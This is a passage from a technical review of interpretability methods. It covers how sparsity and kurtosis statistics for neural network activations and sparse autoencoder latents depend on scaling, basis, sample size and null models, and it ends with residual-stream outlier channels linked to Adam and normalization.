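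No scaling of the units in a ReLU network is obviously correct. Multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 leaves the network's output unchanged. The latents of a sparse autoencoder can be rescaled in much the same way. This rescaling doesn't affect a scale-invariant lifetime statistic, but it may change a population statistic a great deal.

Even with sensible scaling, high population sparseness does not show that different inputs activate different units. Lehky, Tanaka and Sereno (2021), in *Pseudosparse neural coding in the visual system of primates*, simulated 100 neurons in two ways. In the first simulation, each stimulus activated a different random set of neurons, and in the second, every stimulus activated the same set. The excess kurtosis was 1.705 in both, but the average correlation between the population's responses to different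 stimuli was 0 in the first and 1 in the second. In 15 sets of recordings from monkey cortex, this correlation ranged from 0.59 to 0.98. It is easy to compute for a network layer and worth reporting alongside population sparseness.

*Building DNN Acoustic Models for Large Vocabulary Speech Recognition* (2014) measures the fraction of 512,000 examples on which each hidden unit of a speech network is active, then plots the units in order of that fraction. The curve's average height shows how sparse the layer is, and its flatness shows how evenly activity is spread across the units. The curves were mostly flat, with a few units at either end nearly always on or nearly always off.

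### The basis

The vector (1, 0, 0, 0) can be rotated into (½, ½, ½, ½). Its length is still 1, and if every other vector rotates with it, the angles between them don't change. But L0 rises from 1 to 4, and Gini falls from 0.75 to 0.

Kurtosis can change even more. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) models a transformer's hidden state as one enormous entry, with standard normal noise in the rest. With 1,000 entries and an enormous entry of 1,000, the kurtosis is about 996. A rotation that spreads this entry evenly over all the coordinates adds about 31.6 to each and leaves the noise normal, so the kurtosis falls to about 3. The rotation loses no information, because it can be reversed exactly.

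Anyone computing a concentration statistic needs a reason to choose one set of coordinates over another. The usual reason is a nonlinearity that acts on each coordinate separately. For example, rotating (1, −1) clockwise by 45° gives (0, −1.41), which a ReLU maps to (0, 0). Applying the ReLU first gives (1, 0), which rotates to (0.71, −0.71). Because the order matters, a network with rotated neurons would compute something else.

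*The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) reports supporting experiments in which activation functions built around a different set of directions made the activations cluster around those directions instead of around individual neurons. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) adds that an axis is special only if the task makes real use of the nonlinearity on it. For example, a ReLU unit that is positive on every input behaves like a linear unit, so there is little reason to treat its axis as special.

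In the residual stream, the architecture gives no such reason. A layer multiplies the stream x by a matrix W_in, applies its nonlinearity σ, and multiplies by W_out before adding the result back. For any rotation Q, with transpose Qᵀ:

1. Replace x with Qx.
2. Replace W_in with W_in Qᵀ. Since QᵀQ is the identity, the nonlinearity receives W_in QᵀQx = W_in x, as before.
3. Replace W_out with QW_out, so that the layer's output matches the rotated stream.

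*SliceGPT* (2024) proves that rotating the residual stream throughout the network, from the embedding to the final readout, and adjusting the weights to match does not change the model's output. *QuaRot* (2024) uses the same fact to remove outliers by rotation before compressing a model to 4 bits. The proof relies on RMSNorm, a normalization step that divides the stream by its length, because rotation preserves length. The older LayerNorm also subtracts the mean of the coordinates, which treats the direction (1, 1, …, 1) differently from the others, as *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) points out.

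Two copies of a model can give identical outputs but have very different residual-stream kurtosis. Trained models have special residual-stream coordinates, which *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) provisionally attributes to the Adam optimizer.

Structure can also lie in directions that don't line up with any single unit. In *Disentangling Representations Through Multi-Task Learning*, Vafidis, Bhargava and Rangel (2024) trained small recurrent networks and transformers to judge the position of a point from noisy observations. Only about 10% of the recurrent networks' units were active at a time, while the transformers' activations were not sparse. Both kinds of network represented the point's two coordinates along nearly perpendicular directions, although individual units responded to both coordinates. The transformers learned this representation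 from fewer training tasks, yet unit sparsity alone would have made them look less organized than the recurrent networks.

Some vectors come with natural coordinates. In an attribution over the words of a sentence, each entry corresponds to a word, and in output weights over a vocabulary, each entry corresponds to a token. A sparse autoencoder's activation function fixes the coordinates of its latents, which makes them special to the autoencoder but not necessarily to the network.

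### Sign, centring and cut-off

Formulas based on shares need non-negative numbers, but many activations and attributions are negative. Suppose four words have attributions of 5, −4, 1 and 0. Taking absolute values gives a Gini of 0.45, squaring gives 0.54, and setting negative values to zero gives 0.67. Absolute values are suitable for measuring how many words affected the output in either direction. Setting negative values to zero is suitable for measuring how many words supported the output, but the result leaves out the second word's strong negative effect.

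Centring matters when a unit has a baseline. If a unit's activations on four inputs are 10, 10, 10 and 14, its Gini is 0.07. Subtracting the baseline of 10 raises this to 0.75, and subtracting the mean of 11 and taking absolute values gives 0.25. Kurtosis is 2.33 in all three cases. But kurtosis computed across units can change when baselines are subtracted, because each unit has its own baseline. When Lehky and colleagues subtracted each neuron's spontaneous activity, single-neuron kurtosis stayed the same, but the distribution across neurons had a much heavier tail.

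The effect can be large for sigmoid units, whose activations lie between 0 and 1. *Representation learnt by SGD and Adaptive learning rules* (Park, 2022) applied the Hoyer measure to a layer of 256 such units. A sigmoid unit outputs 0.5 when its input is zero. If 255 of the units output 0.5 and one output 1, the Hoyer measure would be 0.002, and subtracting 0.5 from every activation would raise it to 1.

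Counting active units requires a cut-off unless the network produces exact zeros. *Sparse Coding Models Can Exhibit Decreasing Sparseness while Learning Sparse Codes* counts a unit as active if it fires more than four spikes. The choice of cut-off can make the same layer look dense or sparse. If activations follow an exponential distribution, 90% of them exceed a tenth of the mean, 37% exceed the mean and 5% exceed three times the mean. It is better to report the count at several cut-offs, each defined relative to a typical activation, because rescaling the activations changes the count at a fixed cut-off.

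Exact zeros can be artefacts too. Lehky and colleagues recorded ten repetitions of a 140-millisecond window, so the lowest nonzero rate they could measure was about 0.7 spikes per second, and anything slower usually appeared as zero. Rounding a network's activations to a few bits likewise turns small values into zeros.

Some researchers pass scores through a softmax before computing entropy. The softmax turns each score xᵢ into the share exp(xᵢ/T) / Σ exp(xⱼ/T), where a lower temperature T gives the largest score a larger share. For the scores (2, 1, 0, 0), the exponential entropy is 1.67 at T = 0.5, 2.85 at T = 1 and 3.65 at T = 2. Dividing the scores by their sum instead gives 1.89. Doubling every score has the same effect as halving T, so the result depends on the units of the scores, even at T = 1. The softmax also gives every zero a positive share, and it turns a vector of zeros into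 an even distribution.

### How many inputs

The kurtosis of n values cannot exceed n − 2 + 1/(n − 1), so estimates from small samples can be biased far downward. In *Speaking Stata*, Cox (2010) drew 10,000 samples of 50 values from a skewed distribution with a true kurtosis of 113.9. The estimates averaged 11.8, and none could exceed about 48.

Rare features have the same problem. Suppose an on/off unit fires on one input in 10,000, so its true kurtosis is about 9,998. In a random sample of 1,000 inputs, there is a 90% chance that it never fires and its kurtosis is undefined. If it fires once, the kurtosis is 998, which is the highest value a sample of this size can give. If it fires twice, the kurtosis is 498.

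Even in a large sample, a single value can largely determine a statistic. Replacing one of 10,000 values from a standard normal distribution with 20 raises the kurtosis from 3 to about 17.6, but moves the Gini coefficient of the absolute values only from 0.414 to 0.416.

Gini also has sampling error, and it tends to be too low in small samples. For an exponential distribution the true value is 0.5, but the average over samples of ten is 0.45. Multiplying by n/(n − 1) removes the bias in this case. Gini can also look more precise than it is when it is close to 1. A unit that fires on 1% of inputs will typically fire between 7 and 13 times in a sample of 1,000, so its Gini will be between 0.987 and 0.993 and its kurtosis between 75 and 141. Both ranges reflect the same near-twofold uncertainty about how often the unit fires.

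Measuring lifetime kurtosis reliably may take thousands of inputs. Dong and Hu computed it for a convolutional network on samples of 100 to 50,000 images. It rose with the number of images, levelling off in the convolutional layers only after about 10,000, and was still rising quickly in two of the fully connected layers. The 806 images used in the monkey experiment would have been too few for this network and may also have been too few for the monkeys.

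The number of units affects population sparseness in the same way. Lehky and colleagues (2021) measured an excess kurtosis of 2.24 in 66 neurons recorded together and −0.72 in groups of 10 assembled from separate recordings. The difference almost disappeared when they drew random groups of 10 from the 66, which suggests that it came mostly from the number of neurons rather than the recording method.

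When a statistic depends on sample size, the simplest remedy is to report that size and compare only samples of equal size. Recomputing the statistic on random subsets of increasing size shows whether it has levelled off. For language models, resampling whole documents is safer than resampling single tokens, because neighbouring tokens are not independent.

Cox also mentions quantiles and L-moments as alternatives to kurtosis. One quantile measure divides the distance between the 1st and 99th percentiles by the distance between the 25th and 75th. It is about 3.4 for a normal distribution, and one extreme value among 10,000 barely affects it. But it is undefined for a latent that is zero on so many inputs that the 25th and 75th percentiles are both zero. L-moments are averages of sorted values with fixed weights, and the second L-moment divided by the mean is the Gini coefficient. Measures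 that resist outliers are a good choice if the extreme values are glitches, but if those values come from the rare inputs that a latent detects, it is better to collect more of those inputs.

### Averaging or pooling

A researcher with many inputs can compute a statistic for each input and average the results, or pool all the activations and compute it once. Pooling loses the distinction between population and lifetime sparseness. The three cases at the start of this section all have a pooled Gini of 0.75, because each has four 1s among sixteen entries.

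Pooling activations across inputs can produce a concentrated distribution even when no single input has one. Suppose activations are normally distributed across units on every input, with mean 0 and a standard deviation of 1 on 90% of inputs and 10 on the rest. The kurtosis is 3 for each input but about 25 for the pooled data, because the pooled tail comes from the inputs with large activations. A high pooled kurtosis may therefore reflect a few unusual inputs and be a poor guide to how activation is distributed across units on any one input.

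Averaging each unit's activations over inputs before computing the statistic measures how evenly the units are used overall, as the Gini coefficient of firing rates does.

Averaging also requires a choice between the mean and the median. Dong, Liu and Hu (2017), in *Comparison of IT Neural Response Statistics with Simulations*, list a median lifetime kurtosis of 1.88 for the monkey neurons but a mean of 3.50. A few very selective neurons account for much of the gap.

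### What to report

Park describes the calculation well enough for someone else to repeat it: the Hoyer measure across 256 hidden units for each of 10,000 test images, averaged over the images. In general, a reader needs to know:

- the layer, whether the values come from before or after the nonlinearity, and any rotation or rescaling of units;
- the exact formula, including whether kurtosis has 3 subtracted and whether Gini has the n/(n − 1) correction;
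- the treatment of signs and baselines, and any cut-off or softmax temperature;
- the number of units, including dead ones, and the number and source of the inputs;
- the axis, the order of averaging, and what happened to vectors of zeros.

A paper can state all of these choices in one sentence, such as "We computed the uncorrected Gini coefficient across all 3,072 post-ReLU activations in layer 6, without centring or rescaling, for each of 100,000 random tokens of held-out web text, and report the median, leaving out 212 tokens on which every unit was zero."

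## Comparing the number with a network that has no learned structure

Stating every choice behind a number makes it repeatable but doesn't show whether it is high. A ReLU layer with random weights can have a Gini coefficient of 0.71 across its units. If the sums that enter the ReLU are normally distributed around zero, half of them become zero and the positive half has a Gini of 0.414, so the layer has a Gini of 1 − ½(1 − 0.414), or 0.71. Biases that lower every sum by one standard deviation raise the layer's Gini to 0.91. Anyone who reports a Gini of 0.9 as a sign of learned structure therefore needs a null model to compare it with.

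### What each null model keeps

Every null model removes some structure and keeps the rest, and a difference from it is evidence only about what it removes.

| Null model | What it keeps | What it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian data with the same mean and covariance | each unit's average and spread, and the correlations between units | heavy tails, exact zeros and other non-Gaussian structure |
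| Rotated activations | lengths of activation vectors and angles between them | alignment with individual units |
| Shuffled tokens | trained weights, frequency of each token | word order and context |
| Noise in place of token embeddings | trained weights | token identity |
| Re-randomised weights with matched norms | architecture, text, typical size of the weights in each matrix | everything else the network learned |
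| Untrained checkpoint | architecture, text | everything the network learned, including the size of its weights |
| Autoencoder with frozen random parts | trained network, text, number of latents, target L0 | part of what the autoencoder learned |

The same number can lead to opposite conclusions depending on the null model. A ReLU layer with a kurtosis of 5 looks heavy-tailed compared with Gaussian data, which has a kurtosis of 3. But the random ReLU layer with sums centred on zero has a kurtosis of 5.4, so the ReLU alone could account for the excess.

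Some null models can't change a given statistic, so agreement with them is uninformative. For example, shuffling one unit's activations across inputs doesn't change its lifetime Gini. A TopK autoencoder with K = 32 has an L0 of 32 on both text and noise, so the useful comparison is how well it reconstructs each. Rotating the activations is a good null for claims about neurons but a poor one for autoencoders. If Q is the rotation, an autoencoder can replace its encoder U with UQᵀ and its decoder D with QD, rotate its constant c, and reconstruct the rotated activations exactly as well as it did the originals, with the same latents active.

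### Trained and random transformers

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied to sparse autoencoders a check that others had already used on saliency maps, which mark the pixels that matter to an image classifier. They took Pythia language models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters and compared five versions of each:

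- the trained model;
- a model with Gaussian noise in place of every weight matrix, with the mean and variance of the trained matrix;
- the same, but with the trained token embeddings left in place;
- the model as it was before its first training step;
- a control with trained weights and noise as input, in which every occurrence of a token received a fresh random vector.

For each version, they trained TopK autoencoders on the residual stream at various depths, with 64 latents per dimension and K = 32. They sampled 100 latents from each autoencoder and had Llama 3.1 70B describe them. Given only a latent's description and a text with some tokens marked, the same model then judged whether the marked tokens activated the latent. The score is the AUC of these judgments, and random guessing would score 0.5.

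In the largest model, the scores of the trained and random versions overlapped, while the noise control stayed near chance. The trained and random versions were also much closer to each other than to the control in explained variance and in the cosine similarity between activations and reconstructions. Training some of the autoencoders on ten times as much text, varying their width, or halving K did not change the pattern. The gap between trained and random versions was wider in the smallest model, where random versions scored relatively low. That fits an earlier result from Bricken and colleagues, who could tell a trained one-layer transformer from a random one by its interpretability scores.

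The re-randomised models, which had the same weight norms as the trained model, resembled it more than the untrained checkpoint did, most visibly in the L1 norm of the latents in larger models. Heap and colleagues suspect that this is because training changes the size of the weights. A difference in L1 between a trained network and its untrained checkpoint may therefore reflect only a difference in scale.

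Researchers often put an autoencoder's reconstructions back into the language model and measure how much of the model's predictive performance remains. A random transformer can't provide a useful null value for this metric because it predicts so badly, even with its own activations, that there is no performance to preserve.

### The entropy of a latent over tokens

The statistic that did separate the versions also measures concentration. Heap and colleagues took the examples that activated a latent most strongly, added up its activation on each distinct token, and computed the entropy of the tokens' shares of the total. An entropy of 0 means the latent is active on only one distinct token.

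The entropy rose with depth in trained models, but in random ones it was generally lower and did not rise. For example, in the untrained checkpoint of the 6.9-billion-parameter model, a latent in layer 12 was active on "trainers", whether the text was about tennis coaches, medical simulators or Asics shoes. In a re-randomised version, a latent in layer 20 was active on "Stark" in Starkville, Stark Raving Solutions and Tony Stark. By contrast, a latent in layer 8 of the trained model was active on both "Development" and "Authority" in passages about economic development.

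In this comparison, latents were more concentrated in the random networks, which had learned nothing, than in the trained model, although people usually take concentration as a sign of learning. High entropy is not a sign of learning either, because the noise control also had high entropy throughout. Entropy is more informative alongside a score for how well each latent can be described. In the random networks, high-entropy latents, which are active on many different tokens, tended to have poor descriptions, whereas the trained model also had some with good descriptions.

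Token entropy is a rough proxy for abstraction, because a latent that is active on "bank" only when the text is about rivers has an entropy of 0 yet depends on context. Heap and colleagues computed the entropy from each latent's strongest examples, so their measure leaves out weak activations, which may fall on different tokens.

### Where a random network gets its sparsity

Heap and colleagues consider two explanations for their result. Either the sparsity comes from the text and random layers preserve it, or random layers add sparsity of their own.

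The first is easy to show for a linear layer. Suppose an input is a sparse combination of directions plus some noise, x = Dz + ε, with most entries of z equal to zero. Multiplying by any matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z + Wε. The directions are now the columns of WD, but the coefficients z are unchanged, so they are just as sparse. Text is very sparse in this sense, since each position holds one token from a vocabulary of tens of thousands.

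To examine the second explanation, they generated data from 512 sparse features in 256 dimensions, with about five features active at a time, along with Gaussian data with the same mean and standard deviation. They passed both through a random two-layer ReLU network and trained autoencoders on the inputs and on the outputs. At the same explained variance, autoencoders trained on the inputs could be much sparser for the feature data than for the Gaussian data, but this difference was small for autoencoders trained on the outputs. A random network therefore seems to turn even Gaussian noise into data that an autoencoder can code sparsely. Pre-trained word vectors and their Gaussian controls also became easier to code after passing through a random network.

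The paper's main plots measure sparsity as the L1 norm divided by the square root of the L2 norm. This measure depends on scale, so multiplying every latent by 4 doubles it. A random network that only shrank its inputs could therefore appear to make them sparser. The versions of the plots that use L0 and the Hoyer measure are safer to read.

They don't settle which explanation matters more in language models. In the noise control, scores fell to near chance once tokens lost their consistent vectors, which suggests that the good descriptions, at least, depend on the text. But the control used trained layers, so passing noise through random layers would be a more direct test.

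### Autoencoders with random parts

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained transformer and varied how much the autoencoder could learn. The 3,200 planted features in their first experiment were all equally common, and TopK recovered nearly all of them while BatchTopK recovered almost none. In a more realistic version, feature frequencies ranged from about 3 in a million inputs to 6 in 100. TopK then recovered 43% of the features, while BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka (which trains nested dictionaries of increasing size) recovered only 7–9%, although all four architectures explained about 71% of the variance.

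The recovered features were almost all among the most common, which helps explain why reconstruction was so much better than recovery. With this frequency distribution, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all feature activations, and the most common 43% account for nearly 99%. Explained variance gives more weight to common features, whereas the recovery rate counts every feature once. A low recovery rate is a problem for someone looking for a rare feature, but it overstates how much of a typical activation the autoencoder gets wrong.

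TopK's result shows that the task was at least partly possible. Korznikov and colleagues attribute this result to TopK's hard limit on how many latents can be active for each input, which allows fewer alternative codes. They did not see the same advantage on real activations.

For those, they used the residual streams of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, with 32 latents per dimension. Alongside each full autoencoder they trained three restricted ones:

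- a frozen decoder, whose directions stay at their random starting values;
- a soft-frozen decoder, whose directions must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting values;
- a frozen encoder, whose weights stay random while the thresholds and the decoder learn.

The restricted versions scored close to the full autoencoder on three tests, with 0.87 against 0.90 on automated interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on probing with a single latent, and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing. The editing test swaps latent values between two cities, such as Paris and Tokyo, so that the model's output places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language spoken there. The score averages how often the targeted fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same.

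These figures are for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, and each is the score of whichever restricted version did best on that test. No single version matched the full autoencoder on everything, as the BatchTopK results at an L0 of 160 show:

| Version | Explained variance | Probing, 1 latent | Probing, 5 latents | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full autoencoder | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
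| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The frozen decoder in this table also contains some information about the data, because its random directions were drawn from a Gaussian distribution with the same covariance as real activations.

On Llama-3-8B, the best restricted version of BatchTopK scored 0.75 on single-latent probing and 0.52 on editing, compared with 0.77 and 0.53 for the unrestricted version. The editing result means little because an edit that does nothing scores about 0.5. Such an edit never changes the targeted fact but always preserves the others. One frozen decoder on Llama explained none of the variance and scored at chance on probing, but still scored 0.485 on editing.

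Judging the small gaps on Gemma requires knowing how noisy the tests are. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) ran the same tests on one fixed Gemma autoencoder with five different random seeds. For a difference between two single scores to be reliable, it had to be at least 0.035 for single-latent probing and 0.016 for automated interpretability. So a probing gap of 0.03 could be noise, but an interpretability gap of 0.03 is probably real. The restricted versions usually did worse than the full autoencoder, though often not by much. When Korznikov and colleagues trained each version three times, the full autoencoder was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for single-latent probing and 20 of 30 for editing.

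The soft-frozen decoder is only partly random. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point has the form 0.8r + 0.6u, where r is the random start and u is a unit vector at right angles to r. If training makes u the direction of a real feature, the latent has a cosine of 0.6 with that feature. This is far above chance, since random pairs of directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02 in absolute value. Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that the constraint makes it practically impossible for a latent to match a given feature exactly, but a partial match may be enough to pass the tests. Tightening the limit to 0.95 lowered the editing score only to 0.68, but that limit still allows a cosine of 0.31 with a feature.

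The fully frozen decoder is the cleaner test of whether learned directions matter, and it was much worse at editing. But its probing score was close to the full autoencoder's. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that this is because, among tens of thousands of latents, some will correlate with almost any concept by chance.

### Controlling false discoveries among latents

If a researcher checks 30,000 latents against a label such as positive sentiment, many will look related to it by chance. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) addresses this by giving each latent its own null model, a fake copy called a knockoff. The experiment used 4,096 sentences from film reviews and the 512 most active latents from one layer of Pythia-70M.

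1. Generate a random Gaussian copy of each latent. The copies have the same correlations with one another as the originals do, but add no information about sentiment.
2. Fit a logistic regression that predicts sentiment from all 1,024 columns, with an L1 penalty that pushes most coefficients to zero.
3. For each latent, subtract the size of its copy's coefficient from the size of its own. Call the result W.
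4. If a latent is irrelevant, W is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of latents with W below −t therefore estimates how many irrelevant ones have W above t.
5. Choose the smallest t for which that estimate, plus one, is at most 10% of the number of latents with W of at least t. Keep those latents.

The threshold was 0.158, and 129 latents passed. On average, at most 10% of the selected latents should be irrelevant, provided that the copies have the right distribution. That is doubtful here because latents are never negative and are often exactly zero, whereas Gaussian copies take negative values and are almost never zero. The 10% is therefore only approximate.

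Enkhbayar concludes that about 75% of the 512 latents carry no signal relevant to the task. The method does not support this, because a latent can fail the knockoff test for other reasons. It may duplicate another latent, or its effect may be too weak to detect in 4,096 sentences. It may also represent something unrelated to sentiment well, such as Arabic script. Passing does not prove learned structure either. A latent in a random transformer that is active only on the token "terrible" would predict sentiment and could pass easily. Knockoffs guard against chance correlations with a label, but a random network is still needed to tell whether the correlation required training.

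### Where training does make a difference

Given the null results, a high interpretability score, good reconstruction or a low L0 isn't enough to show that an autoencoder has found features the network learned. The autoencoder may still have found some, and other measurements separate trained from random cases much more clearly.

One test is whether a latent reappears when the autoencoder is trained again. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK autoencoders on GPT-2 that differed only in their random starting weights. They called a latent stable if at least 95% of the other autoencoders had a latent whose cosine similarity to it was 0.7 or more. About 52% of latents were stable. For a GPT-2 with random weights, the stable share collapsed, even though its latents could still get high interpretability scores. A soft-frozen decoder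 should fail this test too. Latents from two runs could share the same learned part u, but their random parts would be nearly at right angles, so their cosine similarity would be only about 0.36.

Removing stable latents also damaged reconstruction and next-token prediction far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. But an unstable latent may still reflect real structure. When Gerasimov and colleagues planted 20 features in a single plane among 80 ordinary ones, the autoencoders reliably found the plane but divided it into different directions on each run.

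Comparison with a random dictionary can also show whether sparsity alone explains a trained autoencoder's success. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) compared a trained autoencoder with a random encoder on tasks such as matching entries between libraries of formal mathematics. Both had 131,072 latents and the same sparsity, and both gave extra weight to rare latents. The trained autoencoder did significantly better than the random encoder in 16 of 17 comparisons, and the random encoder did worse than the original dense activations in every case. The researchers had fixed in advance how many wins would count as success, which makes the result more convincing.

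Only some interpretability metrics pass this kind of check. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026), scores for how well latents match human labels on images fell sharply for an untrained autoencoder and for random activations, while a popular monosemanticity score barely changed. Chanin found that, when 500 latents were removed at a time, two benchmark scores that measure how removing latents affects probes got worse as the autoencoder trained.

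A separate dispute is whether sparse autoencoders beat simpler methods, rather than random ones. *AxBench*, a 2025 benchmark by Wu and colleagues, found that they lagged behind simple baselines at steering Gemma models and at detecting concepts. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) attributed this partly to poorly chosen latents. They matched latents to the topic tags on Stack Exchange posts, kept the 50 best matches for each forum, and tuned the steering strength for each latent. Steering Gemma-2-9B then worked about as well on several forums as LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains relatively few parameters, but not as well as asking for the topic in the prompt. Autoencoders with low and high L0 did about equally well, whereas Wang, Hu and colleagues reported that results depended on sparsity.

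Jørgensen and Hansen did not put an autoencoder with random parts through the same selection, so this reply doesn't address the frozen baselines. It does show that steering results depend heavily on which latents a researcher picks, so a fair comparison would also have to use the best 50 latents from the random autoencoder.

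## Kurtosis and sparsity of neuron and residual-stream activations

Random rotation is an especially useful null model for the residual stream. The architecture gives the stream's coordinates no special role, so rotating them should leave their statistics roughly unchanged, but in transformers trained in the usual way, rotation greatly lowers the kurtosis.

### Testing for special coordinates

If feature directions are random, a feature of length 1 in a residual stream with 1,280 coordinates contributes only about 1/36 to a typical coordinate. Drawing every coordinate from a normal distribution and rescaling the result to length 1 gives a random direction, so each feature's contributions look like normal draws, as does the sum of many features. If the coordinates are arbitrary, the kurtosis across them should be about 3, the value for a normal distribution, for any token.

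Elhage and colleagues introduced this test in their 2023 work on privileged bases. A basis is privileged if something in the network or its training makes its coordinates special. They were following up Tim Dettmers's finding that certain coordinates of large transformers held values up to 20 times larger than any other. A kurtosis far above 3 shows that the coordinates are special, but a kurtosis of 3 doesn't show that they are arbitrary, because features that line up with coordinates could have normally distributed strengths.

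In one model with 200 million parameters, 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates in a typical layer exceeded 6 in absolute value at least once in about 131,000 tokens. The kurtosis, computed for each token and then averaged, was far above 3 in the original coordinates and almost exactly 3 after a random rotation.

They then ruled out two possible causes:

- LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the coordinates and learns a separate scale for each. A model whose normalization did neither had tails at least as heavy.
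- Floating-point arithmetic loses accuracy when it adds large and small numbers, so a network might benefit from keeping its largest features in separate coordinates. But rotating a trained model's weights barely changed its loss, and models trained with random rotations between the stream and the layers performed as well as the original.

When the built-in rotation was the same in every layer, the residual stream had a kurtosis of 3, but the heavy tails reappeared once the model rotated the activations into the coordinates of the layers' weights. When each layer had a different rotation, the tails almost disappeared. So the special coordinates are those of the stored weights, and they become pronounced only if many layers share them. This suggested that the heavy tails are caused by the optimizer, the algorithm that updates the weights during training.

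### Adam and normalization

Adam has been the usual optimizer for large networks for about a decade. It divides each weight's average gradient by the typical size of that weight's past gradients. For a gradient of (1, 0.1), plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) moves the first weight ten times as far as the second, while Adam's first step moves both by the same amount. Rotating the coordinates so that the gradient lies along the first axis would make Adam's first step follow the gradient exactly. Training therefore depends on the choice of coordinates with Adam but not with SGD.

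Elhage and colleagues suspected Adam but did not try another optimizer. A later replication with a model of 12 million parameters, trained on simple children's stories, did. Excess kurtosis passed 100 with Adam and stayed near 0 with SGD with momentum, which needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss. *From Attention to Activation* compared more optimizers on a GPT-2 model with 130 million parameters:

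| Optimizer | Kurtosis | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Adam | 140.0 | 26.6 |
| RMSProp | 70.5 | 27.4 |
| SGD with momentum | 5.0 | 25.3 |
| SGD without momentum | 3.2 | 33.4 |
| OrthoAdam | 3.0 | 26.8 |

RMSProp, like Adam, rescales each weight's gradient separately. OrthoAdam applies Adam's rule to randomly rotated gradients, then rotates the update back. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so lower is better. The SGD models trained eight times longer than the others. The one with momentum ended with a lower perplexity than the Adam model, so a good language model doesn't need high kurtosis.

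Adam is only part of the explanation. When the OrthoAdam model's normalization layers learned a separate scale for each coordinate, its kurtosis rose from 3 to 381. In *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*, He, Noci and colleagues (2024) kept a variant of Adam but removed the normalization layers, with other changes to keep training stable. In a model with 7 billion parameters, kurtosis peaked below 10, compared with more than 600 in the standard design. They conclude that extreme outliers come from the combination of normalization before each layer and a separate learning rate for each weight. Their figures are not directly comparable with the others because they first average each coordinate's squared activation over inputs and don't subtract a mean, so a layer without outliers scores 1 instead of 3.

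Adding each layer's output to the residual stream also helps outliers persist. *The Quantization Benefits of Residual-Free Transformers* (2026) proves that, with random weights, this addition doesn't average away the stream's excess kurtosis. If the output is close to normal and has the same variance as the stream, the excess falls by a factor of about 4. Mixing all the coordinates with a random rotation would divide it by about a third of the number of coordinates, or several hundred in a typical model.

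### Outlier channels and massive activations

A high kurtosis across coordinates may come from just one or two of them. Residual-stream coordinates are also called channels, and an outlier channel is unusually large on most tokens. Massive activations are more extreme values that occur in a few channels on a few tokens. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found them in channels 1415 and 2533 of LLaMA2-7B, on the starting token and the first full stop or line break. These activations can be 100,000 times larger than others, and they hardly vary with the input. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) found similar stability across inputs and layers in Qwen3-4B, which has no special start token.

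*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) traces massive activations to a few early feed-forward layers, which greatly amplify any token that aligns with a particular direction. The residual stream carries the result to later layers. Normalization turns the affected tokens into nearly identical vectors, which attract attention from later tokens. Attention moves information between tokens, and each attention head must divide a total weight of 1 among the tokens available to it, even when none of them contains useful information.

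*From Attention to Activation* (2024) tried to separate the effects of attention and the optimizer. Its modified attention rule, softmax-1, lets a head's attention weights sum to less than 1. The table shows kurtosis, averaged over layers, for two models with about 130 million parameters.

| Change | GPT-2, first token | GPT-2, other tokens | Llama 2, first token | Llama 2, other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
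| None | 515 | 142 | 435 | 170 |
| Softmax-1 | 175 | 144 | 208 | 181 |
| OrthoAdam | 446 | 20 | 436 | 170 |
| Both | 10 | 7 | 4 | 7 |

In GPT-2, the attention rule mainly affected the first token and the optimizer mainly affected the rest, and the paper concludes that the two phenomena are unrelated. The Llama 2 results don't fit this conclusion, because neither change alone lowered the kurtosis of the later tokens, but both together lowered it to 7. The paper's headline result, a fall in kurtosis from 1,657 to 3.1 in a larger GPT-2 model, is for the first token. For the other tokens, kurtosis fell from 352 to 3.0.

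A channel can be essential to a model and still contain almost no information about the text. *Quantizing Recurrent Language Models Is Easier Than You Think* (2026) tested this on transformers with 1.3 billion parameters. In a standard transformer, zeroing the dominant channel at the input to the attention layers raised perplexity from 15.7 to 449, but replacing the channel with its average over tokens raised it only to 16.9. The model needed the channel mostly as a constant, although the zeroing test alone would have suggested that it was a very important feature.

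Vemula (2026), in *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust*, measured the size of outliers separately from their structure. One hypothesis is that outliers arise because the residual stream has to hold both working memory and the final answer. Vemula tested this with a transformer that has two streams, a scratch stream that layers can overwrite and a protected stream from which the model reads its prediction. If the hypothesis were right, the protected stream should have no outliers.

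Excess kurtosis measured the size of the outliers. A second statistic divided the largest channel's mean absolute activation by the median channel's. For structure, Vemula recorded the fraction of layers in which the same channel was the largest (persistence), and that channel's size on the first token relative to its size on all tokens (start-token concentration). These are the results for models with 290 million parameters:

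| Model | Largest channel / median | Persistence | Start-token concentration |
|---|---|---|---|
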